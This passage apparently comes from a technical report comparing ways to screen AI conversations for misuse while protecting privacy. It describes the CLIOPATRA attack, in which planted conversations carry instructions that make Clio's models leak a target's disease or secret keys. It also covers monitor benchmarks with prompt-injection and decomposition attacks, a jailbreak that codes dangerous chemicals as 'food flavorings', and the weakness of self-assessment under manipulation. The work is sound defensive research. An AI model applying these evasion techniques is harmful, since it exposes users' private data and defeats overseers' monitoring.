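Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an outsider could extract one person's medical history from Clio's published cluster descriptions. In their attack, CLIOPATRA, the attacker already knows the person's age, gender and at least one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. The attacker opens accounts and submits conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster. These conversations bring the cluster up to the minimum size and contain instructions meant to make Clio's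 models repeat the target's details.

The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio that they had built, not Anthropic's own system. For each of 100 targets, they mixed one invented medical conversation with 1,000 real chatbot conversations from a public collection. They tried models from four families. An attacker who guessed the disease without seeing Clio's output was right for 22% of targets.

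| Models in the copy of Clio | Summaries naming the disease | Correct disease, simple text search | Correct disease, language model reading the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 73% | 71% | 81% |
| Gemma | 39% | 37% | 44% |
| Llama | 51% | 37% | 42% |
| Claude | 49% | 34% | 39% |

The two right-hand columns include lucky guesses, because the attacker guesses when the output reveals nothing. In another version, the attacker answers only when the disease appears in a matching cluster description. With Claude models, that attacker answered for 17 of the 100 targets and was right every time. With Qwen models, it answered for 65 and was right for 64, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 65%. Clio's prompts were written for Claude, so the Claude result is the better guide to Anthropic's system.

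Larger datasets made the attack much harder. When the attacker knew five symptoms and Clio ran on Claude models, the attack produced an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Every test also included the target's conversation. If Anthropic sampled its traffic at random, the attack would succeed only when the sample contained that conversation and enough of the planted ones. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a privacy system should protect every user, and that exposing even two people out of 100 would be a serious breach.

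Across the four versions of Clio, the attacker could read the disease from 163 cluster descriptions, and the auditing model, Clio's last layer of protection, flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common information. This also weakens the reassuring result of Clio's own audit, which used a scale with the same cut-off. A description can score well on that scale and still identify someone to a reader who knows a few facts about them.

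The attack also worked outside medicine. In a test with programming requests, it recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 conversations. The conversations included an explicit request for the key to appear unchanged, which probably made it more likely to remain in the summary.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic. They say the company acknowledged the risk and was considering better filtering of sensitive content and tighter limits on access. They also quote Anthropic's report that testers in a later outside audit could not identify any users. They object that the audit did not consider that outside researchers, or people who know them, could plant conversations in a study's data. Anthropic has already published cluster descriptions from its pilot with outside researchers, so this possibility is worth testing.

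This attack does not apply directly to internal safety runs, because outsiders can't read the results. But those runs have no minimum cluster size, and a dishonest employee with access would not need to plant anything. The leakage in the first column of the table also happened before any attack, because the rewriter kept the mention of the disease.

### Leakage through quotation

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measures a simpler kind of leak. Each of its 3,000 artificial conversations has a 60% chance of being planted with *canaries*, which are unique strings such as invented email addresses and phone numbers. The test then clusters the conversations and checks whether any canary appears word for word in a cluster's published description.

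When the descriptions quoted example conversations, they revealed canaries from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. A high rate is to be expected when 60% of conversations contain canaries, since quoting just two at random would reveal at least one canary in 84% of clusters. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted canaries leaked, so the risk to any one person was much lower than the risk that a description would expose somebody.

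Mehta then removed clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and had software mask anything that looked like contact details. No canaries leaked after that, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The masking rules included patterns for the canaries themselves, so the test was easy to pass. The test also would not have counted a description such as "the only dentist in the village" as a leak.

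CanaryBench computes its embeddings from word counts and builds its descriptions from quotations or keywords, without a generative rewriter. The result therefore supports only a ban on quotation in the rewriter's instructions, and doesn't estimate how often a paraphrasing model leaks private information.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much one conversation can affect what a system publishes. For any two datasets that differ in a single conversation, and any set of possible outputs, it requires

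P(output from dataset 1) ≤ e^ε × P(output from dataset 2) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy. A system meets the requirement by adding random noise to its results.

Annamalai and colleagues ran their attack on URANIA, a system like Clio that has this guarantee. With Claude models, the attacker's accuracy fell from 100% to 65% at ε = 50 and to 48% at ε = 25. With Qwen models, it stayed at 100% at ε = 50 and fell to 51% at ε = 25. The noise sometimes makes URANIA name a disease that nobody in the cluster has, so the attacker can no longer trust the descriptions.

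The formal guarantee at these settings provides almost no protection, since e²⁵ is about 72 billion. The researchers chose the values for comparison with Clio and say these values would probably be inadequate in practice. Even so, URANIA's output is noticeably less useful than Clio's and covers fewer topics. URANIA also protects conversations individually, so a user with many conversations gets less protection.

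Differential privacy suits published statistics much better than it suits safety screening. A screener's verdict on a conversation is supposed to depend heavily on that conversation, and this is exactly what the guarantee limits. If each verdict had to satisfy it, then, ignoring the tiny δ,

recall ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, recall could not exceed 2.7%. Matching the 78% recall of the self-assessment method described earlier, at the same false-positive rate, would require an ε of at least 4.4. An operator can publish noisy counts of each kind of misuse, but the same noise prevents it from tracing the accounts involved.

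### When the private detail is the dangerous one

The details that identify people are often the ones that make an output harmful. The summary "Helps to find a person's current address" could describe a search for an old school friend or for a former partner in hiding. A threat against a named school is more urgent than a violent scene in a story, but the two may look alike in a summary that omits the name. Clio's broad definition of private information also covers small organisations, so a plan to break into one company's network could become "Explains network security".

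Quantities such as doses are rarely private, but they may be dangerous only when combined with a private detail. For example, a normal adult dose of a painkiller could poison a two-year-old, but it looks safe if the rewriter removes the child's age. In the CLIOPATRA tests, Claude's summaries kept the age in 22% of cases and the symptoms in 27%. Keeping them that often is a privacy failure in a published report, but a screener for dangerous medical advice would need them kept much more often.

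Tamkin and colleagues accept this trade-off for Clio and note that its privacy measures may hide important clusters, including some about public figures. An operator can reduce the loss by replacing each private detail with the property that matters for safety. Replacements such as "a named private individual", "a specific school" and "a child under three" reveal little about anyone and still keep harmful outputs distinct from harmless ones.

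This doesn't help detect a group of accounts targeting the same person. For that, software can replace each name with a code computed from the name and a secret key. The same name always gets the same code, so 40 accounts asking about one person would share a code that doesn't reveal the name to a reviewer. The code belongs in a separate field for exact comparison, because embedding it would produce nothing useful. Misspelled names would get different codes, and anyone who obtained the key could check guessed names against the codes.

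The operator can also keep a detailed record that only software reads and a redacted one for people. Privacy then depends on who controls the detailed record.

### Keeping the text with the customer

OpenAI and Anthropic have both built monitoring systems for business customers along these lines. Many of these customers want *zero data retention*, meaning that the AI company keeps no prompts or replies after processing a request. The company then can't review them later in the usual way. Anthropic had begun to require 30 days of storage with Claude Fable 5, and its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found this difficult.

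OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic's equivalent, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. The companies describe the two systems as follows.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
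|---|---|---|
| Where the prompts and replies stay | With the customer, or on OpenAI's servers under the customer's encryption keys | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses this |
| What the software analyses | Patterns across related interactions | A rolling window of traffic |
| What the AI company's staff see | The category and severity of an alert | No review by Anthropic staff is required |
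| Who investigates an alert | The customer, who may choose to share content with OpenAI | The customer |

Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and its staff review them. According to OpenAI's documentation, the law may also require human review of content stored on OpenAI's servers. The documentation also describes a separate arrangement, Safety Retention, for investigating or preventing severe risks. Under it, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers, and its staff may read content that classifiers have flagged. In Anthropic's system, customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer who doesn't select them gets less protection.

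When Anthropic's system detects a threat, it creates a "Safety Case" that the customer's security team can retrieve. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a case contains neither prompts nor replies. It could contain a generated summary, or just a category and a list of times. Neither company's announcement mentions summaries or embeddings as part of the screening, and neither does OpenAI's documentation of its data controls. These systems are evidence that the companies want to detect patterns across conversations without letting their staff read them, but not that they rewrite or embed anything to do it.

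If such a system used a rewriter, the rewriter's mistakes would be hard to find. The AI company's staff couldn't compare its summaries with the original outputs, so they would have to test it on other data or rely on customers to report errors. Customers can report false alarms, because they receive the alerts and can look up the conversations behind them. They are much less likely to notice a harmful conversation that the rewriter made look harmless, since no alert would prompt them to read it.

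## Alternatives to embedding a rewritten text, and ways to combine them

Two summaries can have nearly the same embedding even if one reports a dangerous dose and the other a safe one. An operator can avoid this by having a language model read the summaries instead of embedding them. Other methods don't need a separate rewriter. A classifier can read the raw text in context, the model that wrote the text can assess its own conversation, or the operator can train an embedding model to do the rewriter's work. The operator can also train a guard model to score paraphrases consistently. Several of these methods can run side by side.

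### Letting a language model judge the summaries

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. A language model first summarises each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted, what happened in the outside world, and details such as the languages used. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report that breaks down the kinds of use, assigns a level of harm, and cites interactions that a reviewer can check.

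Suppose a user asks Claude to click a button on a web page. The click could be a test of the page or part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases, but a report on several hundred interactions can show which is more likely.

A language model can use details that an embedding blurs, such as the size of a dose, and can also recognise harms that nobody has listed. Anthropic's prompt gives examples for each level of harm and asks the model to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the examples didn't explicitly cover and a search for similar known cases would probably have missed.

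Omissions are still a problem. Anthropic's staff judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough to decide about harm and 98% complete enough, but both grades allow minor gaps. The reports are harder to check, and a detail appears in one only if both steps keep it. If the first summary keeps a detail 96% of the time and the report then keeps it 90% of the time, it reaches the report in 86% of cases. The operator can limit the effect of losses at the second step by having the model rate the harm in each interaction as well as in the report.

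The second step costs little compared with the first. At Haiku 4.5's price of $1 per million tokens read, reading a 100,000-token interaction costs 10 cents, while reading its 300-token summary costs 0.03 cents. But the method doesn't improve privacy, at least as Anthropic runs it, because the summaries have the same access restrictions as the original text.

### Tests of summarising and extracting before judging

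*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested hierarchical summarisation on CUAHarm, a benchmark it introduces of harmful tasks for agents. CUAHarm includes 52 computer-use tasks, such as disabling a firewall or adding a hidden administrator account, and 52 ordinary harmful requests. Nine models attempted the tasks in an isolated system while other models monitored them. The basic monitor judged each action as it happened and flagged the whole run if any action looked malicious.

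These monitors detected an average of 77% of runs on the computer tasks and between 83% and 100% on the ordinary requests, depending on the agent and the monitor. Individual commands often look innocent. In one example, an agent copied photographs to an upload folder in preparation for stealing them, and a monitor that saw only the commands judged the run harmless.

Tian and colleagues report that hierarchical summarisation raised detection by up to 13% for two monitors watching the same agent, with the larger gain for the newer monitor. The basic monitors had detected about 75% to 77% of that agent's runs, so the improvement amounts to between five and seven of the 52 tasks.

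A more serious weakness than the test's size is that every task was harmful, so Tian and colleagues could not report a false-positive rate, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Summarising may simply have made the monitors more likely to flag any task, harmful or not. The summaries also let the monitor assess all the steps together, which could have helped even without rewriting.

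*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) does include harmless runs. The benchmark has about 6,200 records of agents at work and covers two kinds of attack. In a *decomposition attack*, the user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. In a *prompt injection*, an email or other outside text contains instructions that the agent follows as if the user had given them.

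One of their monitors makes two model calls. The first extracts relevant quotations from the conversation, and the second judges only those quotations. This resembles a rewriter followed by a judge, except that the extractor keeps the original wording. The table compares it with three other monitors running on the same model, Gemma 4 26B. Recall is measured at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. A flag is *timely* if it comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the step that carries out the overall goal.

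| What the monitor does | Decomposition: recall | Decomposition: timely | Injection: recall | Injection: timely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Reads everything, judges the overall intent of the requests | 95.6% | 16.6% | – | – |
| Reads everything, judges the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Extracts quotations, then judges them | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

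Extracting first made almost no difference to recall, although it needs two model calls per agent message instead of one. Recall depended much more on what the monitor had to judge. The monitor that judged the overall intent of the requests never had a false-positive rate below 63% on injections, so it has no result for them.

These recall figures overstate how useful the monitors would be in practice. Harmful conversations are rare in real traffic, so at a 10% false-positive rate nearly all flags would be false alarms. Most of the monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the harm appeared. Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same data they used for the results, which also inflates the timely figures. When the thresholds were chosen on separate data, the timely share for decomposition attacks fell by about 12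 percentage points on average.

### Judging the raw text in context

Classifying the raw text avoids the risk that a summary will drop a detail, but the classifier may misclassify a reply if it isn't also given the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who told the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings". Anthropic's older system used one classifier for requests and another for replies, so the reply classifier had no information about what the term meant.

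The researchers replaced both with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the request and then checks the reply as the model writes it. Reading the request and reply together makes a private code much easier to recognise. A rewriter that also received the request could decode it too.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the older system, so the researchers added a first stage that uses less. In their final version, this stage is a *linear probe*, a linear classifier applied to internal numbers that the model already computes when writing the reply. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

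The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, both expressed as log-odds:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The table compares four versions. People tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons from each version, and an attack that worked on more than five of the eight counts as a serious weakness.

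| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

This greatly reduces the computation needed. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system adds only about 1% more computation. The system refused 50 of every 100,000 queries in real traffic. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so its false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%, far below the 1% in the earlier examples. But the classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and ordinary users seldom write anything close to those topics.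 A screener for fraud or bad medical advice would face many more borderline cases.

The evidence for greater security is weaker than the evidence on cost. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none.

This kind of classifier can interrupt a reply while the model is writing it, which a rewriter can hardly do, but it gives the operator no readable account of what it found. It needs training data for each kind of harm, and scoring each exchange separately would not reveal a spam network whose individual messages are all acceptable. The probe also requires access to the first model's internal computations, which a business that rents a model from another company normally doesn't have.

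### Letting the first model assess its own conversation

Self-assessment, Anthropic's method of having Claude judge each conversation right after it replies, takes little compute for a similar reason. The *KV cache* holds intermediate results the model stores as it processes text. Zhang and colleagues explain that the whole conversation is already in the cache when the reply ends, so the model only has to read a short instruction and write a few tokens. Claude states whether it refused, whether the request was potentially harmful, what type of harm it involved, and how urgently a person should look at it.

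The method flagged 94% of high-priority conversations at the same 1% false-positive rate at which it flagged 78% of potentially harmful ones. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, puts the added computation below 2%. It also describes a test of four model sizes, where recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. The method should therefore improve with each new model, without anyone having to build a better screener.

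Self-assessment also seems to depend less on labelled examples than an embedding classifier does. When the researchers removed all fraud examples from the training data, recall on fraud stayed at 80% to 90% or more, according to 凤凰网.

The main objection to self-assessment is that it is not independent. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a prompt that gets the model to help may also lead it to report that nothing is wrong. A small separate classifier interprets text less well, but the attacker's prompt has not already influenced it.

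The headline recall can't settle this, because the assessment covers harmful requests that Claude refused as well as those it answered. Claude has already recognised the harm in most of the requests it refuses, so these should be easy to flag. Suppose Claude refused 70% of the potentially harmful conversations and self-assessment flagged 90% of those. An overall recall of 78% would then mean that it flagged only 50% of the conversations in which Claude helped:

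0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

These shares are invented, but an operator who wants to screen outputs should ask for recall on answered requests alone.

A test of self-assessment as a live filter supports the concern. 凤凰网 reports that blocking replies based on the assessment reduced attackers' success only from 79% to 54%. A blocked attacker knows immediately that an attempt failed and can try another wording. Anthropic therefore runs the assessments where users can't see them, groups the flags by organisation each night, and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team.

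Used this way, the method has found misuse that Anthropic's other tools had missed. 凤凰网 describes more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, and a group that used Claude to automate romance and investment scams. These cases show that self-assessment can be useful despite shared blind spots. For a company that runs its own model, it is probably the best-value method here for later review, provided that a different model checks some of the same traffic.

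The one-sentence explanation in each assessment could also serve as the rewritten text. The operator could embed and cluster these explanations without paying for a second model to read the conversation. But if the model that wrote the assessment failed to detect the harm, its explanation wouldn't mention it either.

### Building the rewrite into the embedding

A rewriter's summary may be used only to produce an embedding. *LLM2VEC-GEN* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to produce the embedding of a text it would write, without writing it.

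The training begins with 160,000 questions, which the model answers. A separate embedding model, the teacher, turns each answer into an embedding **e**. The researchers then append ten special tokens to each question. As the model processes these tokens, small added networks turn its internal vectors into a second embedding, **ê**. Training reduces the squared distance

‖**e** − **ê**‖²

so that **ê**, which the model computes from the question alone, comes close to the embedding of its answer. A second training goal requires the model to be able to reconstruct the answer from the ten tokens. The original language model stays unchanged, and only the special tokens and the added networks learn.

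After training, the model needs to process each text only once. For a document to be searched, the researchers add the instruction "Summarize the following passage". The resulting embedding approximates that of a summary, without the model having to write one. This is close to what a rewriter and an embedding model do together.

On 41 standard tasks, the largest version averaged 61.9, compared with 56.8 for its teacher. Clustering improved most, from 40.6 to 49.8, and classification rose from 72.5 to 77.6. Both kinds of task require grouping differently worded texts together, so they resemble safety screening more than most of the others do.

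The researchers also tested HyDE, an older method that writes out several hypothetical answers and embeds them. With the same language model, it scored 81.6 on classification but only 32.4 on clustering. Writing the text out may therefore be worth the extra computation for some tasks, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

BehnamGhader and colleagues also measured how often a search using the embeddings found harmful material. For each of 520 harmful requests, they searched 1,796 passages, some harmful and some from Wikipedia, and checked whether a matching harmful passage appeared in the top five results.

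| Model size (parameters) | Teacher | LLM2Vec-Gen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 31.5% | 25.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 46.7% | 36.2% |
| 4 billion | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| 8 billion | 54.2% | 45.0% |

Lower figures are better for a search engine. The model would refuse a harmful request, so the embedding represents a refusal, which doesn't resemble the harmful passages. But this could weaken a safety screener that compares requests with stored harmful outputs, because it would find fewer matches. A rewriter's refusals hide harmful text in the same way.

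The effect might still be useful for screening requests, because an embedding near those of refusals would suggest that the request is harmful. That would work only for harms that the model recognises. It also depends on which model's answers the embeddings are trained on, because training on the smallest model's answers led to more harmful search results.

Nobody appears to have tested LLM2Vec-Gen on screening AI outputs. Its training used single questions and cut texts off at 512 tokens, so its performance on long conversations is especially uncertain. An operator would also lose the written summary, which reviewers can read and entailment checks can compare with the source. The model can turn its ten tokens back into text, and an AI judge rated over 81% of these texts valid continuations of the request, but a valid continuation may differ from what the embedding captured.

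### Screening raw and rewritten text together

The fallback described earlier screens raw text only when a check rejects the rewrite. An operator can instead screen every output twice, once as raw text and once as normalised text, and flag it if either screener does.

In the earlier invented example, the raw-text screener caught 60% of reworded harmful outputs and the normalised-text screener caught 84.5%. If their misses are independent, both miss an output with probability 0.4 × 0.155 = 0.062, so together they catch about 94%. On harmful outputs in ordinary wording, where the raw-text screener caught 90%, they catch about 98% together under the same assumption.

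False alarms add up too. If each screener flags 1% of harmless outputs, independently of the other, together they flag

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199

or nearly 2%. For 100,000 mostly harmless outputs, this means almost 1,000 extra false alarms.

The two screeners' misses are unlikely to be independent. Both screeners may use the same embedding model and learn from examples with the same labels, so both can miss a kind of harm that is absent from those examples. Some replies are also hard for any screener, such as one that is dangerous only because of something the user said a week earlier. If the raw screener misses everything that the rewriting screener misses, the combined recall on reworded outputs is 84.5%, the same as with rewriting alone.

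For cases in between, let m₁ and m₂ be the shares that the two screeners miss, and ρ the correlation between their misses. Then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

With a correlation of 0.3, both screeners miss 11.5% of the reworded outputs, and combined recall is 88.5%.

That is still 4 points better than rewriting alone, but at up to twice the false-positive rate. For a fair comparison, the operator could tighten both thresholds so that each screener flags 0.5% of harmless outputs. If this lowered their recall to 55% and 81%, the combined recall with the same correlation of 0.3 would be about 86%, only 1 point more than rewriting alone at a 1% false-positive rate. With independent misses, it would be about 91%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on how much the two screeners' errors differ.

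Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence that combining different types of detector makes their errors differ more. On about 7,000 exchanges from attempts to extract weapons information, their probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also improved detection more than combining the two classifiers, even though all three were trained on similar data. A guard model that reads the raw text and a screener that embeds summaries may likewise work better together than two embedding screeners.

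The operator can measure how much the two screeners' errors overlap by running both on labelled harmful outputs. Out of 200 reworded harmful outputs, both screeners would miss about 12 if their errors were independent and 31 if their errors overlapped completely.

Running the rewriter on every output may be unnecessary. If a raw screener with a low threshold sent only the most suspicious 10% of outputs to the rewriter, the cost of summarising 100,000 conversations would fall from about $180 to $18. But the raw screener handles reworded outputs badly. If it sent 85% of them to the rewriter and the second stage caught 84.5% of those, overall recall on reworded outputs would be about 72%.

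### When the two scores disagree

The table shows what happens if 100 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, all 100 are reworded, and the two screeners make independent errors at the original thresholds.

| Raw text | Normalised text | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged | 51 | 10 | 84% |
| Passed | Flagged | 34 | 989 | 3.3% |
| Flagged | Passed | 9 | 989 | 0.9% |
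| Passed | Passed | 6 | 97,912 | 0.006% |

Reviewers should start with the outputs that both screeners flag, because most of them are harmful. In practice, the harmful share would be lower than 84%, because both screeners are likely to flag some of the same harmless outputs, such as crime stories.

Outputs that only one screener flags are mostly harmless, but they contain 43 of the 100 harmful ones. They also help locate faults in the pipeline. If only the normalised text is flagged, the rewriter may have decoded slang or verse that the raw screener missed, or it may have invented something. If only the raw text is flagged, the rewriter may have toned down or omitted the harmful content, or followed instructions hidden in the reply. The raw screener may also have reacted to alarming words in a harmless text.

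At $1.50 per false alarm, having people review all of these disagreements would cost about $3,000, many times more than the summaries. A strong language model could first read the raw text and summary for each case and pass on only those that still look harmful. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the cases it doesn't pass on, especially those where only the raw text was flagged, because a model from the same family as the rewriter may accept the rewriter's misleading summaries.
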